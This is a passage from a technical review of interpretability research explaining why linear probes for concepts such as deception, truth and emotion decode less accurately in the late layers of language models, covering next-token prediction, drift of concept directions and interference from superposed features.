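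The same study tested whole-text embeddings from each layer. On several kinds of task, performance dipped in the middle layers and usually peaked in the last few, though not always at the final one. The late decline on those tasks was confined to the very end of the network, whereas Skean and colleagues often found the best layer near the middle.

For concepts rather than word identities, the most direct measurement comes from Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*. They built difference-of-means vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as compassion and cruelty, from stories that expressed one or the other. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, they projected 3.3 million story tokens onto these vectors. They then correlated each projection with how strongly the current, preceding and later words leaned toward one side of the pair:

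| Words compared with the projection | Correlation by depth |
|---|---|
| Current word | 0.36 near layer 1, 0.075 at the output |
| Preceding words | Levels off around layer 12, 0.44 at layer 22 |
| Later words | About 0 at the start, 0.14 at layer 22, 0.21 at layer 32 |

The projection's correlation with later words kept growing for another twenty layers after its correlation with preceding words leveled off, so part of that growth probably reflects anticipation of coming words. A projection that only summarized the story so far would also correlate somewhat with later words, because a story about cruelty tends to stay about cruelty, but that correlation should have leveled off along with the one for preceding words. At layer 22, the projection still tracked preceding words much more closely than later ones.

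### Neurons that suppress and deplete

If late layers remove content, some of their neurons should write against what is already in the stream. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, looked for such neurons after finding that models survive surprising damage. They deleted single layers and swapped neighboring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, the largest with 6.9B parameters. The models generally kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, but deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic. From these and other experiments, the researchers proposed four overlapping stages:

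1. Early layers combine neighboring tokens into words and names.
2. The next layers build features from the context, and probing accuracy rises while the prediction barely improves.
3. From about the midpoint, layers convert these features into candidates for the next token.
4. The final layers sharpen the prediction by removing obsolete features that add noise to it.

Part of the evidence for the last two stages comes from neurons' output weights. Each MLP neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, and multiplying that vector by the unembedding shows which tokens' scores it raises or lowers. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens, while suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of a small set. Prediction neurons appeared around the model's midpoint, were most common about 85% of the way through, and then became rarer. Suppression neurons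 were most common in the final layers, where they outnumbered prediction neurons.

A neuron can lower a token's score without deleting a concept. Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons may delete earlier features, rule out invalid tokens, or adjust the model's confidence. In some Pythia models, the prediction became less certain in the final layers, which fits an adjustment of confidence better than a sharpening of the prediction. Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative.

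Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared what a neuron writes with what it reads, which is closer to a test of deletion. In most recent models, a neuron has two reading vectors, a gate and a linear input, and its contribution to the stream is

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out,

where x is the normalized activation and Swish is a function that passes large positive values and nearly blocks large negative ones. Suppose w_out points the opposite way from w_in. When the gate is open, the neuron then subtracts some of whatever it detected along w_in. If w_out and w_in point the same way, the neuron amplifies it.

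In all 12 models, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models, the median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. The negative tendency was weaker than the positive one. About half of the neurons in layers 7 to 11 of Llama 3.2 3B wrote clearly along or against a direction they read, and most of these amplified it. The late layers had relatively few such neurons.

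A neuron's weights also show only what it can do, and its actual effect can depend on context. One neuron in OLMo-7B that Gerstner and Schütze classified as depleting the word "again" reinforced it in some contexts. In GPT-2, which has no gates, suppression neurons are concentrated in the final layers but depletion neurons appear mostly in the earlier ones, so the two measures don't identify the same process. Gerstner and Schütze left it to future work to disable the neurons and see what changes.

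### The timing of the turn

If the turn toward prediction causes the decline, the two should happen at similar depths. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, located the turn in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1B to 32B parameters. They fitted a tuned lens at every layer and found the directions in which its learned correction was strongest. They then measured how similar these directions were between neighboring layers. The similarity rose over roughly the first 20% of depth, stayed nearly level for the next 59%, and fell over the last 21%.

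In that last phase, the layers' updates to the stream grew by up to ten times and, in seven of the eight models, occupied fewer directions. The plain logit lens ranked the model's final choice first at only 3–10% of positions in the middle phase, but at 30–50% in the last phase. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that these last layers write the winning token in the format the unembedding reads. The phase took up nearly the same number of layers regardless of model depth, so it is a smaller share of a deeper network.

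Two other studies also found that much of the change happens in late layers. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) used tuned lenses to track each word's surprisal (the negative logarithm of its predicted probability) from layer to layer. In ten models, 60% to 89% of words reached 90% of their total change in surprisal only in the last fifth of the layers.

In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) used linear models to predict brain activity from a language model's activations, with fMRI recordings of three people who listened to 20 hours of podcasts. For OPT-1.3B, the predictions were best at layer 17 of 24, the same layer where the next-token loss of a tuned lens began to fall sharply. The transition was more gradual in Pythia. If the training objective turns later layers toward predicting the next token, the fit to brain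 activity should peak where that turn begins. But the fit also closely followed the dimensionality of the activations, so these results don't establish what causes the peak.

This timing fits some decoding curves better than others. A last phase that begins near a depth of 0.8 could explain emotion accuracy in Qwen3-4B, which was highest at 0.75 and slightly lower at the end. But in the six models Marín tested, accuracy at decoding factual correctness peaked at depths between 0.21 and 0.52, long before this phase. Unless most of the fall comes near the end, or the weakening need to keep information for later tokens matters from the midpoint on, something else must start the decline.

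Looped models, which pass activations through the same block of layers several times, show that depth alone doesn't determine what a layer does. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that each loop often repeats the stages of an entire ordinary network. In retrofitted models, which developers converted from ordinary ones, the loop repeats only the middle stages. The separate layers after the loop, which lead to the unembedding, carry out the final stage.

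### Which concepts should survive

Concepts that directly determine the next word should stay decodable in the final layers, because the model is trained to predict that word. Kazei's refusal probe for Qwen3-1.7B fits this prediction well. It read the last token of the prompt, where a coming refusal almost determines the next word, and it was most accurate at the last layer. The probe for whether the answer would be correct peaked earlier. Correctness does little to determine the first word, because right and wrong answers can begin the same way.

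The clarifying questions that Jalal-Kamali studied are a similar case, since a reply that asks a question often opens differently from one that answers. The curve for these questions stayed level through layer 76 of 80. Marín's probes, by contrast, read an answer that was already in the text, and its correctness may have little effect on the next token. Those probes lost accuracy in all six models. One exception to the pattern is Kazei's refusal probe for Gemma 2 2B, which peaked at layer 19 of 26 even though it too read the last token before the reply.

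These comparisons mix different concepts, datasets and models. A cleaner test would hold the concept fixed and change only its relevance to the next token. A researcher could give a model a true or false statement, followed by a question that it must answer with "true" or "false". Whether the statement is true is of little use for predicting the token right after it, but it determines the answer token, at least if the model answers honestly. If the next-token objective causes the decline, a truth probe should lose accuracy in the last layers at the end of the statement, but lose little or none just before the answer.

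### What would test the cause

Most of the evidence that late layers turn toward prediction is correlational. The findings on the three phases, neuron weights, token-identity probes and concept projections all come from observing trained models, and they would look much the same if concept decoding declined for a different reason. Some experiments did intervene. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz altered the activations that later tokens could read, Rofin and colleagues altered the gradients of small models, and Lys and colleagues altered the residual path. None of them measured whether the intervention changed the late-layer decline in decoding truth, deception or emotion.

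To test whether next-token prediction is the main cause of the decline in decoding accuracy, a researcher could train two models from the same starting weights on the same text, but require one of them to use its last activation to predict the topic or tone of the next paragraph as well as the next token. If next-token prediction is the main cause, the decline should be smaller in that model for concepts that help with the added task, and change little for concepts that help with neither task. If the decline stayed the same for both groups of concepts, next-token prediction would not be the main cause.

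A researcher could use less compute by disabling the depletion neurons in the last few layers of an existing model and training new probes on the resulting activations. If those neurons had been removing the concept, the gap between the two classes' average scores should widen. If the gap stayed the same and only the spread within each class shrank, the neurons had been adding interference.

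## Concept directions change from layer to layer

The model seems to shift toward predicting the next token too late for this to explain the whole decline. Representation drift may also contribute. From one layer to the next, a model may change the direction along which it encodes a concept, as well as the average and spread of its activations. Someone who applies a probe trained on an earlier layer to a later one may then wrongly conclude that the model has lost a concept that is still easy to decode.

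### How a fixed probe loses a concept that is still there

Suppose that at layer 25 the average activations for deceptive and honest replies are a distance δ apart along a unit vector u, and that activations within each class vary with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. A new probe that projects activations onto u then separates the classes by d′ = δ/σ.

The old probe reads along a different direction w, also of length 1. It picks up only the part of the gap that lies along w, which is δ(w · u) = δc, where c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The spread along w is still σ, so the old probe's separation is c × d′. If a new probe would reach a separation of 3, the old one performs as follows:

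| Cosine between old and new direction | Old probe's d′ | AUROC | Harmful texts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 0.87 (a turn of 30°) | 2.61 | 0.97 | 61% |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 0.285 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 7% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1% |

Retraining at layer 25 restores the top row in every case.

The last column assumes that someone also resets the alarm threshold. If the average activation shifts by a vector m between the two layers, every score changes by w · m. This doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on how the examples rank, but a monitor that keeps its old threshold might flag everything or nothing.

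### When the cosine is a poor guide

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the cosine no longer gives the share of separation that the old probe keeps. For example, suppose the old probe reads along the first of two axes and the gap between the classes at the new layer is (2, 2). The direction has turned by 45°, so the cosine is 0.71. If the standard deviation on the first axis is 1, the old probe separates the classes by 2 standard deviations.

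The share of the available separation that the old probe keeps depends on the standard deviation along the second axis. If it is 3, the second axis adds little, so the best new probe reaches a separation of only 2.11 and the old probe keeps 95% of that. If it is ⅓, the best new probe reaches 6.32 and the old one keeps only 32%.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested the cosine rule on pairs of models instead of pairs of layers. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to versions that DeepSeek had trained further on a stronger model's reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 30° to 35°. If noise were equal in every direction, the probes would have kept 82–86% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved. They kept 88–98%, and the loss was smaller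 than the angle implied in all four pairs, though four pairs are a small sample.

A cosine can also be misleadingly high. A few coordinates of the residual stream with very large values can dominate the cosine between two directions. In one of the model families Tsatsos studied, the cosine computed from raw activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were in the training set. Tsatsos therefore divided each coordinate by its standard deviation before comparing directions. Where possible, it is safer to test a probe trained on one layer directly on the other layer's activations.

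### Covariances that drift apart

Belrose and colleagues described drift in 2023 while explaining why the logit lens often fails. For each layer of Pythia 12B, they computed the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together, and measured how similar the matrices were. Two coordinates that appear at layer 4 have such high variance that they dominated the comparison. After the researchers removed those two, similarity fell smoothly with the distance between layers. The final layer's matrix often differed sharply from those of the layers just before it.

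They also applied each layer's tuned lens to the other layers and measured how much its prediction loss increased. The increase was small between neighboring layers and larger between layers whose covariances differed more (the rank correlation between the increase and covariance similarity was −0.78). It was also larger when a lens fitted to layers with the two high-variance coordinates was applied to layers without them than in the reverse direction.

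These measurements show that the overall structure of the activations changes across layers, but they don't isolate any one concept. A covariance matrix reflects everything that varies in the text, so it can change while the direction for truth or deception stays the same. The sharp change at the last layer is still a reason to test a middle-layer probe before using it there.

### How far concept directions turn

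*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) contains the largest measurement for individual concepts, covering 17 concepts, including deception, certainty and sarcasm, in 29 base models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Henry computed a difference-of-means vector for each concept at the final token after each layer. Nearly every concept had 250 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair expressing the concept and the other not. Henry also plotted how far apart the two sets of sentences were at each layer and divided the network into regions at the low points between peaks, which gave about two regions per concept in each model.

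Henry then compared the direction at the first layer of each region with the direction at its last layer. Across the 493 combinations of concept and model, the mean cosine was 0.285, and 91.5% of the cosines were below 0.5. For comparison, Henry computed the direction separately from each half of the sentence pairs at the same layer. In seven models, these two estimates had a mean cosine of 0.970.

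That comparison makes the rotation look somewhat larger than it is. Henry measured the split-half cosine of 0.970 at the peak of the separation curve, where the direction is clearest, but a region starts either at the model's first layer or at a low point of the curve, where estimates are noisier. If the direction didn't turn at all, the expected cosine between a region's two ends would be roughly the square root of the product of their split-half cosines. With 0.970 at the exit, noise alone would produce the result of 0.285 if the split-half cosine at the entry were about 0.08. Estimates might be that poor in the very first layers, where the final token carries little information about the sentence. But more than half of the regions start deeper, so noise probably explains only part of the result.

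The 0.285 also depends on how Henry divided the network, because a concept's direction can turn further over a longer region. The largest turn within a single layer hardly depends on the length of the region. It corresponds to an average cosine of 0.62 between neighboring layers.

The direction at the end of a region is less stable than Henry implies by calling it settled. Where a region ended before the model's last layer, the cosine between that direction and the direction one layer later averaged 0.828, a turn of about 34°. Henry did not measure whether the direction persists to the output.

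To test whether concept directions are more reliable after the rotation than during it, Henry deleted them from the activations and measured how much separation between the classes remained at the final layer. Deleting the direction just after each region removed more separation than deleting the one at the region's peak in 69.2% of the 493 combinations. But the later deletion also leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. Henry therefore ran a control that deleted directions at the same number of layers and at similar depths, chosen without regard to where a region ended. Deleting the directions just after each region removed more separation than the control in only 53.3% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.456).

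An earlier version of this control favored the settled directions in 94.5% of cases, but it compared deletions at an average of 2.57 layers with a deletion at just one, so Henry withdrew the claim based on it. There is still good evidence that the directions rotate, but finding the layer where the rotation slows down does not identify a better layer to use.

With 250 sentence pairs, a concept's direction in Gemma-2-2B would seem to change between layers even if it stayed the same, because the estimates are noisy. The two split-half estimates had a cosine of only 0.760 at the same layer. The concepts were still easy to decode, since probes trained on half of the data scored an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999 on the other half. Henry's fitted curve implies that the difference of means would need about 930 pairs for a typical concept to reach a split-half cosine of 0.95, compared with about 60 in GPT-2.

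Two other studies found that a concept's directions in two layers are less similar the farther apart the layers are. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for risk-taking in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Versions of the same vector taken two layers apart had a cosine of about 0.5. At eight layers apart, the cosine was close to that of random vectors, which is typically only about 0.01 in absolute value in a space of 4,096 dimensions. One vector, for a persona, changed much more slowly and kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 over 14 to 16 layers.

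*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. For one feature at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B, the adjacent layers contained features with very similar directions, but the closest match tended to be less similar in layers farther away.

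### Directions that hold for much of the network

Some directions stay usable across half of the network. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose repeatedly between two tasks, and estimated from its choices how much it preferred each one. They then trained linear probes at 20 layers, from 3% to 95% of the way through the network, to predict these preference scores from the activation at the end of the user's message.

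The probes fell into an early and a late group. Those from layers 29 to 59 had cosine similarities of at least 0.5 with one another, and at least 0.8 between neighboring sampled layers. A probe from any layer after about layer 26 predicted preferences well at the other layers in that range. Early probes were nearly perpendicular to the late ones and transferred poorly, although preferences were already decodable at layer 2, where predicted and actual scores had a correlation of about 0.6.

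In the same experiment, Gilg and colleagues trained a new probe at each layer. The correlation rose to 0.825 at layer 32, about halfway through the network, and then fell slowly through layer 59. The direction was fairly stable over the layers where the correlation fell, so drift is unlikely to have caused the decline, at least in this case.

Gilg and colleagues also found that the cosine between two probes can understate how much they share. They prompted the model to adopt different personas and trained a separate probe for each. At layer 32, the mean cosine between these probes' weights was only 0.09. Yet each probe predicted the other personas' preferences better than expected from how similar the personas' preferences were. Probes with quite different weights can give similar scores when the activations vary mainly in a limited number of directions.

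Some directions also persist across layers in a second Gemma model. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors for steering how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer. In Gemma-3 12B, three vectors taken from layers between 12 and 41 had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, although each came from prompts with a different kind of cue. A fourth did not align with them. In a separate comparison across datasets, vectors had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91, except for one taken from layer 3. That exception resembles the split between early and late layers that Gilg and colleagues found, but the layer-3 vector also came from a different dataset, which could partly explain why it did not align.

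It is unclear why directions stay similar across so many more layers in these Gemma models than in the risk-taking study. Depth alone doesn't explain the difference, because eight layers are about a quarter of the network in a typical 7B or 8B model, while the late group in Gemma-3-27B covers about half. The studies also used different concepts, amounts of data and ways of computing a direction, and any of these could affect the cosine similarity.

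Emotion research often measures a different kind of stability, which is whether the similarities between emotions stay the same from layer to layer. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used 205,200 short stories to compute vectors for 171 emotions at each of the 46 layers of Gemma-2-27B, then compared the pattern of similarities between emotions across layers. From layer 27 to layer 34, the pattern matched the one at layer 31 almost perfectly, with a score of 0.999. The score had risen toward that level from 0.89 between layers 22 and 26. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, similarly report that representations of jealousy become stable in the middle-to-late layers of eight models.

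Hollowell's method cannot detect a rotation that all the emotions share. If a layer turns every vector in the same way, "afraid" stays as close to "terrified" as before and the score stays at 1, but a fear probe from layer 27 could still fail at layer 34. The risk-taking study found that individual vectors soon lost their alignment across layers, while the relations between vectors held.

### What retraining undoes

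Such a pattern would arise if each layer rotated the whole space of activations. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) presents evidence for this. It approximates what a layer adds to the activation h as a linear function, Ah, so the layer multiplies h by I + A. This matrix splits into a rotation or reflection, which preserves all distances, and a part that only stretches. The study found that at every layer, the first part turns the coordinate directions in which the model computes concepts. The MLPs' contribution to this turning grew with depth, while attention's stayed flat.

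A direction can also turn without the model removing anything. Suppose that later layers keep the original gap between the classes and add a larger one at right angles to it. To produce a cosine of 0.285, the new gap would have to be about 3.4 times as large as the original. The gap along the old probe's direction would stay the same size, so the probe's separation would fall only if the activations within each class varied more along that direction than before.

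A drop caused by a shared rotation disappears when someone trains a new probe. Suppose that several layers together multiply every activation by the same invertible matrix, so that h′ = Mh. If the old probe computed w · h, then a new probe with weights w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw gives

w′ · h′ = wᵀM⁻¹Mh = w · h,

which is the same score for every example. The depth curve would stay level no matter how far the concept's direction had turned. In practice, a matrix that strongly shrinks the concept's direction relative to others can still hurt a probe trained on limited data, because the probe has to find large weights for a small signal. Turning alone does no such harm.

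Shared drift can't explain most of the late-layer declines described earlier, because the researchers trained a new probe at each layer. Drift can explain why a probe trained at one layer stops working when someone uses it unchanged at another.

Drift that differs between examples can lower a retrained probe's score. Suppose deception has a separation of 3 along the same direction in medical and financial texts, and later layers move the two topics' directions until they are perpendicular. The best single probe then uses the direction halfway between them. Its separation on each topic falls to 3/√2, about 2.1, and its accuracy falls from 0.93 to 0.86. Training a separate probe for each topic would keep accuracy at 0.93.

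That drop is about as large as many of the falls that Marín measured with a single probe for three subjects. The poor transfer between some of those subjects suggests that the subjects did not share one direction, but this would explain the decline only if their directions moved farther apart after the best layer. A researcher could check this by training a separate probe for each subject at every layer, using questions hard enough to keep the scores well below 1. If the separate probes hold steady while the shared probe declines and transfer between subjects gets worse, uneven drift is the likely cause. If the separate probes also decline, either the gap between the classes has shrunk or the activations within each class have spread out.

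## Interference from other features in the same dimensions

A concept may also become harder to decode in later layers because other features, such as topic, style and likely next words, add more noise along the direction a probe reads.

### More features than dimensions

Models appear to represent far more features than their activations have dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of the features never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that did. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token. An autoencoder can split one of the model's features into several, so 12 million is not an exact count of the model's features, but it is far more than the thousands of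 dimensions a residual stream typically has.

Superposition works because few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) illustrates this with two features stored in one number. Suppose the number is +1 for a sad passage, −1 for computer code and 0 for neither. The number shows which feature is present unless both are, in which case they cancel and the passage looks like neither. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of passages, both occur in one passage in 10,000.

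With many features, a probe's score has three parts. Let fⱼ be the strength of feature j and uⱼ its direction, with the concept as feature 1, and let ξ be anything in the activation that the features don't account for. Leaving out the probe's constant,

w · h = (w · u₁)f₁ + Σⱼ₌₂(w · uⱼ)fⱼ + w · ξ

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from other features. Each of these features contributes in proportion to how strong it is and how closely its direction matches the probe's weights.

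Suppose the activation has 4,096 dimensions, feature directions are random, and each text activates a different set of 300 other features, all as strong as the concept. A probe that reads along the concept's own direction then gets cross-talk with a standard deviation of √(300/4096), or 0.27 times the signal. The separation, which is the signal divided by this standard deviation, is 3.7. Doubling the number of other active features to 600 reduces the separation by about 29%, to 2.6.

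Shi and colleagues point out that a nonlinear probe can sometimes remove cross-talk that a linear one can't, for instance by ignoring small values.

### How much noise a linear probe can cancel

Let δ be the difference between the two class means and Σ the covariance matrix within a class, which the formulas below take to be the same for both classes. A probe with weights w has a separation of

d′ = (w · δ) / √(wᵀΣw).

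The weights Σ⁻¹δ make this as large as possible, and the best linear separation is then

d′² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

The inverse matrix gives the gap less weight in directions with more noise, and it accounts for correlations between the noise in different directions.

Suppose the class means are 3 units apart along the first of two axes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on each axis. The separation is 3. A later layer then adds an unrelated feature that doubles the noise on the first axis. The damage depends on whether the same feature also appears on the second axis:

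| Where the added feature lies | d′ of difference-of-means probe | Best linear d′ | AUROC of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added feature | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.98 |
| First axis only | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| Both axes equally | 1.50 | 2.27 | 0.95 |
| Three times as strongly on the second axis | 1.50 | 2.85 | 0.98 |

The second axis carries no information about the concept, but in the last two rows the probe can use it to measure and subtract the unrelated feature. In the third row, the best weights are proportional to (4, −3). The difference of means puts no weight on the second axis, so its separation stays at 1.50.

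A few strong features therefore do little harm to the best probe in a large space. If the noise is otherwise equal in every direction and the added feature's direction has cosine c with the gap, the best probe keeps at least √(1 − c²) of its separation, however strong the feature becomes. For a cosine of 0.5, that is 87%. If the features point in random directions, overwhelming noise in 100 of 4,096 dimensions would reduce the best probe's separation by only about 1%. Reducing it by a third would take such noise in more than half of the dimensions. Interference that the best linear probe can't cancel has to spread through much of the space, as weak cross-talk from thousands of features would, or lie close to the concept's own direction.

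Real probes are often much less accurate than the best possible probe, because they have to learn from examples which noise to cancel. Marín had 600 activations for LLaMA-2 13B, each with 5,120 dimensions, which is far too few to estimate Σ reliably. Features that a probe trained on more data could cancel may therefore still lower the measured accuracy.

*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn* (2026) found that optimized probes substantially outperformed the difference of means in a vision model that recognizes individual animals. Logistic regression and a support vector machine, both linear classifiers, had nearly the same AUROC at every layer, while the difference of means peaked at 0.77 for the animal's sex. The gap was much smaller in the language model that *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) studied. For telling reasoning from memorization, the difference of means reached a perfect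 AUROC from about layer 18 of 28, and the trained probe by about layer 12. Neither declined in the late layers, but both scored above 0.99 from the start, so the task was too easy to reveal a moderate increase in noise.

### When every activation grows

Activations often get larger toward the end of a network, but this does not necessarily make them noisier relative to the signal. If every activation becomes ten times as large, δ grows by a factor of 10 and Σ by a factor of 100, so δᵀΣ⁻¹δ stays the same.

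Growth in activation size can still affect a probe. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty proportional to the squared length of w, which discourages the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training data. When activations are ten times as large, weights one-tenth the size produce the same scores, and the penalty on them is only a hundredth as large. The same penalty setting restrains the probe much less in a late layer than in a middle one, which could cause a spurious decline in probe performance when data are scarce. The effect may be small, since changing the penalty moved AUROC by only 0.008 on average in the second half of the vision model.

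A fixed alarm threshold is more vulnerable to growth in the activations. Suppose a probe averages 2 on harmless texts and 8 on harmful ones, and raises an alarm above 5. If the activations triple and the probe has no constant term, the averages become 6 and 24, so the typical harmless text sets off the alarm. Dividing each layer's activations by their typical size prevents both problems. Templeton and colleagues rescaled activations this way before training their autoencoders.

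Growth in a real network is usually uneven. If the large late updates that Lombardo and colleagues found add new content without changing the old concept, the noise can grow while the gap stays the same. But in most of their models these updates also occupied fewer directions, which would make the added noise easier to cancel.

### A few directions can hide a concept

A few dominant directions can obscure other features. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied models that process text, audio and images in a single residual stream. They classified five emotions by assigning each activation to the nearest class average. Accuracy was only 0.24 to 0.40, compared with 0.20 for guessing, because one or two principal components dominated all the averages.

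They then whitened the activations, rescaling and decorrelating them so that every direction had the same variance, and the same classifier scored above 0.90. Whitening measures distance in units of noise, so large variation unrelated to emotion no longer determines which average is nearest.

Measuring the gain requires careful testing because the dataset had only 25 examples of each emotion in each format, while the main model's activations have 3,584 dimensions. Whitening fitted to so few examples would separate those same examples almost perfectly, even with random labels. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by using five-fold cross-validation for their probe accuracies.

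The result shows that a simple classifier can miss a concept that is easy to read after a linear transformation. It doesn't compare middle and late layers, so it is not evidence that this problem causes the late-layer decline.

### Compression in the middle, expansion at the end

The first few dominant directions often come from massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few tokens, usually including the first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced their sudden appearance in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. After that layer, the first token's activation kept nearly the same direction across layers and inputs.

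Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, linked these values to an apparent compression of the middle layers. They used matrix entropy, which measures how evenly the total squared size of all token activations in a prompt is spread over different directions. If one token's activation is a thousand times as large as the rest, nearly all the squared size lies along its direction and the entropy is close to zero. When they blocked the MLP update that creates the massive activation in Llama 3 8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

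In roughly the last 15% of the network, the activations spread out again, mainly because the other tokens' activations grow. The first token's activation goes from more than 1,000 times their size to less than 10 times. Linear probes did best at relative depths of 0.25 to 0.75, where the activations were compressed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that compression helps by discarding irrelevant detail.

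That explanation doesn't work well for a probe that reads only the final token, because the low entropy comes from the first token, which isn't in the probe's data. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one direction held 97% of the variance at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, but only 3% once they left out the first token. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% without the first token, so large values must also occur at other positions in that model.

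Probes that average over tokens are more exposed to this interference. Suppose the first token's activation is 1,000 times as large as a normal one. It adds 50 times a normal activation to the average in a 20-token text, and 40 times in a 25-token text. The average then varies mostly with the length of the text, along a single direction. Wang and colleagues averaged over tokens, and their main model is built on Qwen2.5, so this could explain their dominant components.

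### Intrinsic dimension

The middle layers seem to be the most complex by a different measure, intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways in which a set of activations varies locally. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, calculated each estimate from the last-token activations of 10,000 short passages.

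Their method compares each activation's distances to its k-th and 2k-th nearest neighbors. In d dimensions, the number of neighbors within a distance r grows as rᵈ, so the 2k-th neighbor is about 2^(1/d) times as far away as the k-th. That is 41% farther in two dimensions, but only 7% farther in ten.

In five models with 4,096-dimensional activations, the intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10. It peaked roughly between layers 6 and 20 of 32 in four models and between layers 17 and 23 in OPT-6.7B. A second peak near the end was lower, except in OLMo-7B, where it was as high as the first. Shuffling the words substantially reduced the first peak, and untrained models did not have it.

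The two sets of findings are compatible because they measure different things. Matrix entropy compares the vectors of tokens within a prompt and depends heavily on their size, while Cheng and colleagues used ratios of distances to compare the final tokens of different passages. A middle layer can have a very large vector for the first token of each prompt and still have final-token vectors that vary widely between passages.

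Neither intrinsic dimension nor matrix entropy measures the number of features. Suppose each text activates exactly one of 10,000 features, with varying strength. The activations then lie along 10,000 lines, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because activations near any given point vary only along that point's line. Matrix entropy can be near zero for any number of features if one token's activation is large enough. So superposition can't be shown to increase in late layers by their higher entropy, or to decrease by the lower intrinsic dimension of most of them.

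### Direct measurements by layer

Sparse autoencoders come closer to counting features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculated each feature's share pᵢ of an autoencoder's total activation and then an effective number of features,

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

F is 1,000 when a thousand features are equally active, and rarely active features add little to it. Dividing F by the number of dimensions gives a measure of superposition.

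In Pythia-70M, the effective number of features rose in the early layers, fell in the middle ones, rose again and then fell at the end. The second rise is consistent with growing interference, but the final fall isn't. The model has only six layers, so each phase lasts just one or two layers, and Bereska and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

Comparing autoencoders across layers is also risky. Delisle and Tan's autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction. In Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction accounted for much less of the variance at the final layer than in the middle, so a change in feature counts between those depths could reflect how the autoencoder handles that one direction. Features also vary between training runs. Even after Delisle and Tan corrected for the dominant direction, only 44% to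 68% of features recurred in a second run.

The clearest late change is in features that are active much of the time. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined features of Gemma 2 2B that activate on more than 10% of tokens. The number of these features increased sharply just before the unembedding, and many of the late ones were related to the output. Some raised or lowered the scores of all tokens beginning with a particular letter, while others adjusted how certain the prediction was.

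Frequent features could plausibly cause interference, because cross-talk stays low only when features are rarely active. But they tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so 100 of them might occupy only about 50 of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. If these dimensions were unrelated to a concept, a probe could avoid all of them and lose about 1% of the separation between examples with and without the concept. A probe with little training data could lose considerably more. Marín found a large fall in probe accuracy in Gemma 2 2B, but accuracy peaked about halfway through the network, long before frequent features become more numerous.

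Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, directly measured overlap between concepts in three models doing arithmetic. They found the directions that encode each of 108 quantities, such as a digit or a carry, at five depths. For between 78% and 91% of pairs of quantities, the directions aligned more closely than expected by chance. Part of this overlap is unavoidable, because many of the quantities depend on the same digits. The percentages combine all five depths, so they don't show whether overlap increases toward the output.

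### How much of the decline interference explains

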